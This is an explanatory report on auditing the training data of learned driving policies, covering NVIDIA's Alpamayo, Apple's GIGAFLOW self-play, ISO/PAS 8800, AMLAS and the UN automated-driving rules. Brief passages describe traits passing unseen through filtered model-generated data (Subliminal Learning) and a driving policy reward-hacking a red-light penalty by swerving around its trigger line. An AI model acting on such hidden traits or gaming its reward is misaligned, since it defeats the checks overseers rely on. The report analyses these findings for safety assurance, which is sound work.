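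NVIDIA built the model on Cosmos-Reason, its own vision-language model for robots and vehicles. Cosmos-Reason was trained on 3.7 million questions about images and videos. About 24,700 of them were about driving videos, and some of the reasoning in the answers came from DeepSeek-R1, another company's language model. NVIDIA then added 100,000 driving samples labelled by people or by a teacher model such as Qwen3-VL.

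The imitation stage uses 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries, part of which NVIDIA held back for testing. Cheng and colleagues had this kind of dataset in mind. It can be divided into 14.4 million 20-second clips, and a data predicate could run on every one.

Another dataset has 700,000 video segments, each with a written explanation of what the driver did. When people label a segment, they "apply a safety exclusion filter", which removes illegal or unsafe driving. That is close to the guarantee Cheng and colleagues asked for. The automatic procedure, in which a model such as GPT-5 writes the explanation, has no such step. *Alpamayo-R1* puts the human-verified share at about a tenth. If that means 70,000 segments of eight seconds, people have screened about 156 hours, or 0.2% of the driving. NVIDIA may screen the rest in some other way.

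In the last stage the model proposes several explanations and paths for each scene, and reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A language model grades the explanation, and a rule checks that it matches the path. The path itself incurs a penalty of the form

*λ*₁ · (distance from the recorded driver's path)² + *λ*₂ · (1 if it hits something, otherwise 0) + *λ*₃ · (jerk),

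where jerk measures how abruptly the acceleration changes. The recorded driver is therefore still in the score. If that driver cut in sharply and touched nobody, a path that copies the cut-in exactly has no penalty on the first two terms. A clip that slips through the filter can teach the same bad manoeuvre twice.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Who could inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| General pretraining | Images and text on a very large scale | Whoever trained the original model |
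| Preparation for physical tasks | Questions and answers, partly written by other models | NVIDIA |
| Imitation | Recorded driving and explanations | NVIDIA, or an auditor it admits |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own outputs and their scores | NVIDIA, if it keeps them |

The outputs in the last row can't be audited in advance, because they don't exist until training is under way. The choice of scenes also depends on the model. NVIDIA favours scenes where the model's preferences disagree with the score, and mixes in random ones. A record of which clips trained which model would have to include that selection.

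### What the base model brings with it

Even if a developer could show that all 80,000 hours were free of risky driving, that guarantee would not cover the base model, which may have learned from crash videos, forum posts recommending rolling stops, and the traffic rules of countries that drive on the other side of the road. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* organises its safety work around collecting, annotating, curating and maintaining a dataset. A carmaker that downloads a pretrained model took no part in these steps for the pretraining data.

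Alpamayo's base model can't have copied anyone's steering from a web video, because the training represents paths with special symbols that NVIDIA added after the general pretraining. But the base model's knowledge does shape the explanation, and the path depends on the explanation. Developers also want a pretrained base largely for its help with rare situations. The driving logs have few examples of these situations, so the validated logs do the least to correct the base model there.

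Filtering can also fail when one model produces the training data for another. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists so that only plain numbers remained, then trained a second model on them. The second model named owls as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Undesirable traits passed on in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

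A simplified calculation shows why the base model matters. Let *θ* be the starting weights of both models, and let the teacher's weights be *θ* + *d*, where *d* is a small change that gave it the trait. On any input *x*, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*(*x*)*d*, where *J*(*x*) is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student learns to match that output by reducing the squared error, its first step is proportional to

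*J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)*d*.

The dot product of this step with *d* is |*J*(*x*)*d*|², which is never negative. So the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it, whatever the input was about. The argument fails if the student and teacher have different starting weights or architectures.

The experiments covered language models and a small classifier of handwritten digits, and there seems to be no published test on a driving policy. In driving, a teacher policy might tend to follow too closely, a filter might remove every path with a short headway, and a student built on the same base model might tailgate anyway. Recordings of human drivers don't carry this risk, since people share no weights with the network. GPT-5 and Cosmos-Reason come from different companies, so GPT-5's labels probably don't carry it either. Qwen3-VL is openly available, and a driving model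 built on its weights would meet the condition of a shared base. A practical response that takes little effort is to record, with each generated label, which model wrote it and what that model was built on.

### Learning to drive without recorded drivers

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple without any human driving data. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, puts up to 150 road users on a map and sends each one to a series of destinations. In this form of self-play, a single network controls all the road users and learns from all their experience. Training rewards the network for reaching its goals and keeping to its lane, and penalizes it for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh driving.

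A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the stated rate of under $5 per million kilometres, the run costs less than $8,000. The network has only about six million parameters.

The policy outperformed the best specialised policies on three benchmarks, two of which place the car in scenes derived from real recordings. On nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the researchers attribute none of them to its driving. Nine came from sensor noise or from scenes that began with another road user already overlapping the car. On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers consider five of those collisions avoidable and the policy's fault. The developers made these judgements themselves, but they published videos of every reported infraction. In simulation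 the policy drove an average of 17.5 years between incidents, but the surrounding traffic in that test also came from self-play, so the result doesn't measure how the policy copes with people.

The guarantee about risky driving is meaningless here, because there are no recorded clips to check. Yet the simulation is deliberately full of risky driving. Each road user gets its own random weights for the rewards and penalties, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. The network also takes these weights as input, so the same network can drive carefully or recklessly depending on their values. Anyone validating such a car would want to know who can change them.

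### The reward and the simulator as a specification

With self-play, the reward and the simulated world replace the training data as the implicit specification of how to drive. This helps an assessor in one respect, because the reward is short and written down. But a reward only penalizes breaking a rule, whereas a written requirement forbids it.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) list the rewards and penalties from their attempt to reproduce the approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The driver gains 0.25 for reaching a waypoint, loses *C* for crossing a red light, and loses *K*(1 + 0.1*v*) for hitting a vehicle at *v* metres per second. *C* and *K* are drawn at random between 0 and 1 in training and both set to 1 in the tests. In the tests, the penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is therefore 2, the same as for crossing two red lights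 or missing eight waypoints. The total loss is higher because a collision also ends the drive, and with it any further reward. In training, a driver with *C* = 0.1 loses less than half as much by crossing a red light as it gains by reaching a waypoint.

Their policies did far worse than GIGAFLOW's in the CARLA simulator, scoring about 30 against 93 on one benchmark, and the researchers watched recordings to find out why. One cause was that the line on the map that triggered the red-light penalty crossed only the lane entering the junction, so the car could swing into the oncoming lane and drive around it. This is reward hacking, in which a policy collects the reward without doing what its designer meant. Driving around the line explained about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed. In most of the others, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red, which CARLA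 counted as a violation but their own simulator did not.

The stop-sign violations had a more mundane cause. The map stored stop lines and give-way lines as a single type, and because give-way signs are much more common in Tartu, the researchers set no penalty for crossing either. In 62% of the 117 violations, there was nobody the car had to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for someone, but before or after the line. In the remaining 14%, it didn't stop and created a danger. The policy had learned to stop for traffic and ignore the sign, which is also what a network might learn from the few lawful clips in Tesla's data. Here, however, a reviewer would have had no clips to watch, but could have predicted most of this behaviour by reading the reward and the map format.

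The physics needed validating as well. In early experiments the cars took bends at impossible speeds until the researchers limited the friction between tyres and road. The policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where vehicles respond differently, until the researchers also varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% either way.

The reward is not always enough to predict how a policy will behave. Sisask and colleagues believe that their red-light penalty was very similar to GIGAFLOW's, yet GIGAFLOW's policy committed very few violations, and they don't know why. They also found conflicting statements in the GIGAFLOW paper about what happens at stop lines, which is a serious ambiguity if the reward is the specification.

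Simulated traffic also raises the question of coverage. *SHRED* (2026) points out that GIGAFLOW's pedestrians and cyclists obey the same equations of motion as its cars, and *TerraZero* (2026) adds that all its training maps are synthetic. A policy could train on thousands of years of simulated driving without encountering a pedestrian who steps sideways off the kerb. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies which only maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. It proposes rewarding behaviour that a model of human driving rates as likely. That model relies on recordings of human drivers, so how those people drove is again a question for validation.

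A simulator can also be populated without self-play. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy that controlled up to ten surrounding vehicles as well as its own car had no consistent advantage over one that controlled only its own car. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play from lists of nearby objects to camera-like images, so an assessor would also have to ask how realistic the images are. PlusAI, a truck developer, says in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that it already trains its trucks with self-play.

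Labelling errors are no longer a problem for data predicates, because a simulator has the exact position of every road user. Since the risky driving is deliberate, predicates would be better used to count situations, such as merges into dense traffic in front of a lorry. The count would have to run during training, because GIGAFLOW doesn't store its road users' observations. Its learning algorithm also discards up to 80% of the experience as uninformative, so the count should cover what remains.

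### Filtering at the source

A developer can also use reinforcement learning to generate demonstrations and then train a policy to imitate them. This restores a fixed dataset that someone can check. The developer can either penalise the generator for unsafe behaviour or filter out its unsafe demonstrations afterwards. *DiscoDemo* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on a robot arm. The penalty, called "shaping" in the paper, lowers the generator's reward when the arm makes unwanted contact with the scene or presses too hard while inserting a peg. The filter rejects a demonstration if the unwanted contact force exceeds 50 newtons at any moment or stays above 20 newtons for 150 milliseconds, and it sets further limits on the insertion force.

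The comparison covered placing a banana in a bowl and inserting a peg in a board. Unwanted contact is force added up over time, in newton-seconds, and displacement is how far the bowl or board moved:

| Method | Banana: contact | Banana: displacement | Peg: contact | Peg: displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.3 | 1.37 cm | 73.0 | 10.48 cm |
| Shaping only | 15.1 | 1.32 cm | 22.9 | 13.13 cm |
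| Filter only | 8.1 | 1.06 cm | 3.3 | 2.20 cm |
| Both | 6.8 | 1.04 cm | 1.2 | 5.89 cm |

Rejecting demonstrations outperformed shaping on every measure. With shaping, the reward for finishing the task can still outweigh the penalty for unsafe behaviour. In the peg task, shaping reduced contact but increased displacement, so penalising one hazard seems to have made another worse.

Shaping was still useful because it raised the share of successful attempts that passed the filter, from 31% to 50% for the banana and from 24% to 46% for the peg. The researchers collected 3,000 demonstrations for each task. For the peg, the generator would need about 6,500 successful attempts to produce that many with shaping and 12,500 without.

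The figures measure the demonstrations, and don't show whether an arm trained on the filtered demonstrations touches things less. Park and colleagues also note that their safety criteria are specific to each task and that they tested only four tabletop tasks in simple scenes.

Driving demonstrations would be harder to filter. The arm works alone, and its simulator can measure contact force. Most risky driving involves no contact, so the filter would need criticality measures and thresholds instead. Its results would also depend on how the simulated drivers react. If they always brake in time, a generator can learn to cut in sharply, and a filter that checks only for collisions will accept the resulting demonstrations as safe.

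Rejected examples are much easier to replace with a generator than with a fleet of recording cars, because the developer can generate more until enough pass. But when only a small fraction pass, they may all be easy examples, such as merges into a large gap.

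## What do safety standards ask of training data?

ISO/PAS 8800, the main international document on AI safety in road vehicles, requires developers to write requirements for their datasets, keep evidence that the data meet them, and trace them to safety requirements. Developers decide for themselves how good the data need to be, and must justify their choice. The published worked examples deal with recognising objects, not learning manoeuvres. Of four certificates announced between April 2025 and August 2026, three cover a company's processes, one covers a hardware component, and none covers a driving dataset.

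### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It adapts two existing standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that misses a pedestrian against low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on machine learning but, according to its stated scope, does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

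PAS stands for "publicly available specification", though ISO charges for the document. ISO uses this form when an industry needs a document before experts have reached the agreement required for a full international standard. Within six years, it has to become a full standard or lapse.

The ISO document sets out principles that each project can use to build its own assurance argument. It contains no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because, according to its introduction, AI has too many uses in cars and the technology is changing too fast.

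The clause on data takes up about 15 pages. Six of them concern safety analysis, in which developers look for ways the dataset could fall short, the causes, and the safety requirements that each shortcoming could violate. The dataset requirements must then include countermeasures. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, a paper from the chip maker Qualcomm, the standard arranges this work as a V-model like the one for software. The last column below applies each step to a dataset for lane changes:

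| Step | What developers do | Possible evidence for a lane-change dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Turn safety requirements and the ODD into requirements for the data | A rule against copying moves towards a nearby car, linked to the hazard of a side collision |
| Design | Plan what to record, simulate and label | A recording plan that keeps training and test roads separate |
| Implementation | Collect and label the data | The clips, with a log of who labelled them and how |
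| Verification | Check the data against the requirements | Results of running the rule on every clip |
| Validation | Check that the data suit their intended use | Simulated lane changes by a policy trained on the clips |
| Maintenance | Update the data when roads, sensors or requirements change | A record of each version |

The lifecycle seems to combine the verification that Salay and colleagues wanted with the validation that Cheng and colleagues wanted. But "validation" in the Qualcomm paper means checking that a dataset serves its purpose in realistic scenarios. A developer could do that without asking whether the recorded drivers behaved well.

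The German standards body DIN's project entry *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists 2 June 2026 as the start of work on a technical report.

### A traffic-sign detector as a worked example

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, gives an example of applying the document to a component that finds traffic signs in camera images. The example starts by analysing how many stop signs a car could acceptably miss per 1,000 miles, the distance the car needs to brake, and how many images it needs to confirm a sign. This analysis leads to a requirement that the component correctly detect stop signs in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres. Further requirements limit false detections and allow a position error of at most 1.2 metres.

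Developers can't train a network directly on a requirement about missed signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins therefore converts the requirements into a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes. The network has to reach it across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Five requirements for the data follow:

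| Data requirement | What the developers in the example do |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's camera | Use another camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Collect images in Germany and remove the irrelevant signs |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Train the labellers and check a random sample |
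| Every type of UK sign has the same number of examples | Merge rare wildlife signs into one class and use fewer speed-limit signs |
| Every feasible combination of conditions appears | Add synthetic images, because too few show heavy rain |

An assessor can trace the need for rainy images to the danger of missing a stop sign in the rain, which is an improvement over a dataset described only as large and varied. But some of the evidence is weaker than the requirement it supports. Removing German signs does not add the missing British ones. Merging the wildlife signs makes the classes more balanced, but the detector can no longer tell a deer warning from a toad warning.

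The requirement about combinations is also very demanding. The stated ranges allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations of conditions, so the 52,000 images would average about 30 per combination. With 43 classes of sign, there are 74,304 combinations of sign and conditions, which is more than the number of images. Excluding impossible combinations would lower that number, and Hawkins presents the list as simplified. Still, a real developer would need to explain which gaps remained and why they were acceptable.

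### When a check only counts

The Qualcomm paper names nine safety properties from ISO/PAS 8800: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence means information does not leak between the training and test sets. If developers put neighbouring frames of one video in both sets, the network can do well on the test by recognising a scene from training. Recording both sets on the same streets causes a similar problem.

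*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* compares four established methods for finding shortcomings:

- A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the design.
- Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to its possible causes.
- Failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from each possible fault.
- System-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe actions that arise from interactions between parts of a system.

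The paper's examples concern perception, such as missing images of pedestrians at night, but the methods would also suit driving behaviour. For a lane-change dataset, "no" might mean there are no clips of a fast car approaching from behind, and "less" might mean there are too few clips in rain. "Wrong" might mean that some drivers moved left despite the approaching car. A HAZOP could therefore lead a developer to the guarantee that Cheng and colleagues proposed, if someone at the meeting considers that the human driver could be a source of error.

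The paper's sample requirements are far less ambitious. One calls for at least 2,200 frames in a test set, and another for at least 10,000 annotated images for training and validation. In the test cases for the second requirement, a set of 10,000 annotated images passes, while a set of 9,999 fails, and so does a set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated. These cases check only the number of annotated images, so 10,000 badly labelled images would pass. A similar requirement for driving clips would accept 10,000 clips of reckless driving. The introduction presents end-to-end driving as the main use case, but the abstract names perception, which fits the examples better.

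### AMLAS and its argument about data

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, define four criteria for data:

- *Relevance* is how well the data match the setting in which the system will operate.
- *Completeness* is how well they cover the ways in which that setting can vary.
- *Accuracy* is how well the samples and their labels match the truth.
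- *Balance* is how the samples are distributed across classes and conditions.

Hawkins later used the same criteria in the traffic-sign example, so it is not independent support for them. Of those criteria, only accuracy and completeness appear by name among the nine properties in the Qualcomm paper. The others may overlap with properties that have different names, since representativeness sounds close to relevance. Still, two developers could both claim to follow ISO/PAS 8800 and organise their evidence quite differently.

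After justifying the data requirements, a developer following AMLAS produces three datasets and a log of the decisions made in collecting and processing them. The first dataset is for training and tuning, the second for the developers' own tests, and the third for final verification. The third set is meant to make the network fail, so developers should not see it. If they did, they could produce a network that handles those particular examples but still has the underlying fault.

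The argument pattern's main claim is that the data are sufficient, and two claims support it. The first is that data meeting their requirements would make it *possible* to create a model that satisfies its safety requirements. The second is that the data do meet the data requirements. Hawkins and colleagues state that no one can claim that data alone guarantee a safe model. The direct evidence for safety comes from tests of the model. The argument about data gives the assessor more confidence in that evidence but can't compensate for a failed test.

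Developers may also leave a gap in the data if they can justify it. For example, they cannot reasonably be expected to record children running in front of fast cars. This allowance is sensible, but it makes the strength of the safety argument depend on how critically reviewers read the justifications.

AMLAS is guidance rather than a standard, and it was written mainly for supervised learning from a fixed dataset. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a pedestrian emergency brake. The process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, but the learned component again recognises objects rather than choosing a manoeuvre.

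### When the examples are manoeuvres

Checking driving data for *accuracy* can find wrong labels but not bad driving. If a label calls a stop sign a speed limit, someone can compare it with the image and correct it. But a label showing that a driver cut in 5 metres ahead of a lorry is accurate if that is what happened, so the clip passes the check. A developer of a driving policy therefore also needs to check that the recorded action is one the car should copy, which none of the four AMLAS criteria requires.

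Reviewers will sometimes disagree about which actions are acceptable, and how they settle those disagreements can affect the network's accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which a network made 30% fewer errors when three eye specialists settled the labels by adjudication rather than majority vote. Reviewers of risky driving might also do better to discuss disputed clips than to vote on them.

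*Balance* can do harm if a developer applies the traffic-sign rule to manoeuvres. Lane changes made up 3% of the driving that Naumann and colleagues described. If a developer includes equal numbers of lane-change and lane-keeping clips, the odds of a lane change in the data rise from 3:97 to 1:1, or about 32-fold. Where one in ten drivers would change lane, a network trained on the balanced data would put the probability at about 78%, unless the developer corrected for the change. Sign detection has less of this problem, because a clear image of a stop sign leaves little doubt about the right answer.

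Driving also has to be safe over time. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, which adapts AMLAS to policies that learn by trial and error, recommends judging sequences of steps instead of single pairs of situation and action. Its example is a delivery robot that may spend no more than 20 time steps in hazardous zones, a limit that no single step can break on its own. Similarly, a driver who changes lane six times in a minute may be driving badly even if they leave a safe gap each time.

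This version of AMLAS replaces the three datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. The four criteria then apply to the simulator, which must reproduce real motion accurately, cover the operating environment and supply inputs like those the real system will receive. The training plan must also make the policy explore enough different situations.

### An assurance argument for changing lanes

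Suppose that a developer makes this top claim: on motorways in daylight, the car does not move left when a car approaching in that lane would have a time to collision below 2 seconds. Tests of the finished policy provide the direct evidence. The claims about data below follow the AMLAS criteria, with two additions for acceptable actions and traceability:

| Claim about the data | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
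|---|---|---|
| The data requirements make a safe policy possible | A pilot network trained on data that meet them passes its tests | A network with another random seed may fail |
| The clips are relevant | Road types and sensors match those planned for the car | The policy's own errors may lead to situations that the drivers avoided |
| The labels are accurate | Experts relabel a random sample | Neither set of labels shows a car that the sensors missed |
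| The clips are complete | After filtering, at least 100 lane changes remain for each combination of weather, traffic and closing speed | Nobody may have listed a condition that matters, such as low sun |
| The clips are balanced | Lane changes are about as common as in ordinary traffic | The most dangerous situations may have too little influence on training |
| The actions are acceptable | A computer runs the rule on every clip, and reviewers find no risky lane change in 30,000 random clips | Nobody has shown that a residual rate of 1 in 10,000 is low enough |
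| Only these clips trained the policy | A list of clips and a training log | A pretrained base model also learned from other data |

Better auditing would help with some of these doubts, such as those about labels, but not with situations that the policy's own errors create.

Because this top claim is a written rule, a runtime check could also enforce it, and that check would probably be stronger evidence than anything in the table. For merging on a wet road, the developer has no complete rule to run on the clips, so the claim about acceptable actions would depend almost entirely on the reviewers.

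A new international standard may eventually resolve the doubt about the residual rate. Experts from China and the United States will lead its development, according to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a Chinese news report in German. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said that automated driving should have no more than one failure per 10,000 hours of operation, and that the project would divide this allowance among the AI subsystems. The plans also include requirements for developing datasets.

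A failure rate for a car does not translate directly into a limit for its training data. But if the policy made risky manoeuvres exactly as often as they occurred in its data, a limit of one per 10,000 hours would mean one in 1.8 million 20-second clips. To show that the filtered dataset of 9.6 million clips met this limit, reviewers would have to watch about 4 million of them without finding a risky manoeuvre. The limit for a single subsystem would be even lower. Evidence that a car met such a target would have to come mainly from driving rather than from an audit of clips.

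### Data quality in other fields

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for analytics and machine learning in any industry. ISO and IEC published four parts in 2024, on terminology, quality measures, management requirements and a process framework, and a fifth in 2025, on governance. A carmaker can use the series for its vocabulary and its ways to measure properties such as completeness, but driving-specific definitions, such as what counts as a risky lane change, have to come from elsewhere.

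Aviation has more specific guidance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for evidence that developers have kept errors in the learning process acceptably rare. Its data-management objectives require an applicant to define the operating conditions and to record requirements for the data's origin, annotation, accuracy, completeness and representativeness. The applicant must also keep the training, validation and test sets sufficiently independent. These objectives overlap heavily with AMLAS and, like AMLAS, were not designed around copying a human's actions.

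*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes EASA's concept paper as the agency's first usable guidance for Level 1 applications, in which AI assists a human. In 2024 EASA added Level 2, in which people and AI work as a team, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on more formal guidance. A car that drives without supervision would be closer to Level 3, which the 2024 version does not cover. Developers of such cars can therefore use aviation as a model for managing data, but aviation has not yet set a precedent for certifying a policy that acts alone.

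### What a certificate attests

Testing companies already issue certificates against ISO/PAS 8800. MUNIK (2025), a Chinese automotive safety company, announced in April 2025 that it had received the first one from the German certifier DEKRA. MUNIK says the certificate covers a development process. In August 2025, SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025) described the carmaker Geely as the first to hold a certificate for AI safety processes. The auditors had confirmed that Geely's "newly established safety process architecture" met the requirements.

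TÜV Rheinland (2026) completed its first such certification a year later, for the "management processes" of a development centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. In its announcement, TÜV Rheinland stresses that datasets can affect safety and that evidence has to include results from them, but the certificate does not cover any particular dataset.

Embedded Computing Design's *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026) reports that SGS-TÜV Saar certified a product, the chip-design company Synopsys's MACsec design, which protects network traffic inside a vehicle. The product comes with a safety analysis and an assurance argument, so certification against ISO/PAS 8800 can extend beyond processes. But the product does not control how a car drives, and its certificate is no evidence that an assessor could certify a learned policy.

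### Is evidence about the process enough?

One argument for certifying processes is that datasets change so often that a certificate for one version may soon be out of date. The Qualcomm paper names this pace as a main challenge for safety evaluation. A good process also applies to the next version and provides information that the clips don't contain, such as who labelled them and why some were removed.

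The lack of agreed criteria is another reason. TÜV Rheinland says on its certification services page that the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 "are not always clearly defined". An assessor can check whether a developer set a limit for risky driving and followed it, but can't easily confirm that the limit is correct when no standard provides one. TÜV SÜD, another certifier, finds that few established procedures produce statistically valid test evidence for AI. Its partner QuantPi offers tests that need no access to training data, which suggests examining the finished system instead, though their partnership concerns machinery rather than cars.

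The case against relying on process evidence is that a careful process can produce a bad dataset. A developer could define "risky" so narrowly that most tailgating doesn't count, then record and justify that decision and follow every other step. The company's process might well be certified to ISO/PAS 8800, but a buyer would be wrong to read the certificate as a statement about the car's training data.

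Direct checks of the data can also supplement process evidence. A computer can run a data predicate on every clip, and one person could watch a random sample of 30,000 clips in about a month, which a carmaker could afford. Independent dataset reviews already exist in medicine, where BSI offers a voluntary assessment of AI models and their training datasets. That service verifies reported performance figures and does not certify every training example, but it shows that a third party can get access to the data.

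Rapid change seems to be the strongest argument for process certificates, but it supports repeating the dataset checks, not omitting them. After an update, reviewers could sample the new clips while a computer reran the rules on all of them. A certificate could then list the dataset version, the rules, the number of clips reviewed and the reviewers' findings. It wouldn't show that the policy was safe, but a buyer could use it to distinguish a developer who had filtered out risky driving from one who had only documented a procedure for doing so.

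## Do vehicle regulations check training data?

Vehicle regulators mainly check how a manufacturer manages safety and how the finished car drives. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving. They require an audited safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after sale, but official outlines list no separate check of training data. A UN group is writing a reference document on AI in vehicles that covers data management, but it isn't due until June 2027.

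### Approval before sale or investigation afterwards

The EU, Japan and South Korea use type approval, in which a manufacturer must show a public authority that a vehicle model meets the rules before selling it. The United States and Canada use self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles comply and the authority can investigate later. An authority could ask to examine training data before sale under type approval, but under self-certification it would usually have to wait for complaints or crashes.

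The UN adopted the new rules in two versions to suit both systems. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) belongs to a 1958 agreement on type approval, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, Canada and China. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on R185, all in favour. Countries that apply R185 recognise each other's approvals, so if one authority approves a car without asking about its training data, the others will normally accept that approval.

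After the June vote on R185, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July 2026 that they had six months to object. R185 will come into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. GTR 26 does not bind any country directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country decides how much of it to put into national law, and that a country that can't adopt it must give its reasons in writing.

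Both versions cover systems that do all the driving within their ODD, including Level 3 systems, which can prompt a person to take over. They do not cover driver assistance, in which a person supervises throughout.

### What an assessor examines

NHTSA's notice divides the draft GTR into six groups of provisions: the driving itself, interaction with users, the manufacturer's safety management, the test environment, the safety case, and monitoring after sale. None is specifically about training data, but data could come up in at least two. An auditor of the safety management system could ask how the manufacturer selects and checks clips, and a safety case could include data claims like those for the lane-change policy.

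The rules leave manufacturers a lot of choice about what evidence to offer. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record on a website that tracks vehicle rules. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) also describes the rules as focused on outcomes rather than fixed test procedures. A manufacturer would have to support any claim that the car is safe partly because of its clean data, but might not mention the data at all if it relies entirely on tests of the finished car.

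Regulators address simulators more explicitly than training data. UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. But when a policy learns by self-play, the simulator it trains in determines much of its behaviour. A manufacturer might test the policy in a different simulator, and checking that one would not reveal a flaw in the training simulator, such as pedestrians that move like cars.

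In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in R185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. GlobalAutoRegs lists the UK paper among the documents for an October meeting where experts were planning the next round of amendments.

### The competent and careful driver

An automated vehicle must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes this as a general benchmark that doesn't depend on the technology. Manufacturers should explain how they define such a driver and allow for national differences. The guidance doesn't treat any one method as better than the others.

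The drivers in a training set may not meet this standard. In the German motorway recordings, 63% of vehicles broke at least one of the rules tested, so a network that copied those drivers perfectly would also copy their tailgating. The manufacturer would need to filter the clips, correct the policy after imitation training or restrict it with written rules.

An assessor could use the benchmark to check the data without watching any clips. Suppose a manufacturer states in its safety case that a competent and careful driver travelling at 30 m/s stays at least 60 m behind a car at the same speed. The assessor could ask what minimum distance the data filter used. If the answer is 31 m, the manufacturer has trained the car on driving that is careless by the manufacturer's own definition. There may be a good reason, such as the car's faster reactions, but the safety case should give it.

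The EU's older rules for fully automated vehicles set a different benchmark. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations, without specifying that the driver must be careful. A policy that reproduced ordinary driving perfectly might therefore avoid unreasonable risk under the EU definition but still fall short of the UN benchmark.

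### Networks that change after approval

A network that kept learning inside the car would soon differ from the one the authority had assessed. In a summary on Mondaq, the law firm Bennett Jones uses the heading "Prohibition on self-modifying AI", but below it describes only an assumption in the framework that automated driving software won't learn in the vehicle in ways that change its driving. An assumption is weaker than a ban, although a manufacturer whose cars violated it would find it hard to rely on the approval.

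Freezing the network makes a data audit easier, since the manufacturer can list exactly which clips trained each version. But the manufacturer can still collect new clips, retrain the network and send the new version to cars already on the road. *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024), which the UN forum adopted that year, recommends that such updates not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. The carmakers' association OICA had already agreed, in a discussion recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that a new version of approval-relevant AI software needs approval.

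In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that authorities instead regulate AI through a manufacturer's "AI management system". According to GlobalAutoRegs, this system would cover the data lifecycle, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. It is also meant to avoid re-approving model updates. The proposal would explicitly make data management part of the assessment. But a sound data process can't replace tests of each new network, because the networks in the motorway study behaved very differently after training on the same data.

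### Guidance that is still in draft

A separate guidance and interpretation document is supposed to help assessors decide what evidence is enough for each requirement. It covers driving performance, safety management, test environments, safety cases and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the UN forum was due to consider it in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027. R185 should already be in force by then, so the first manufacturers may apply for approval while the guidance is still a draft.

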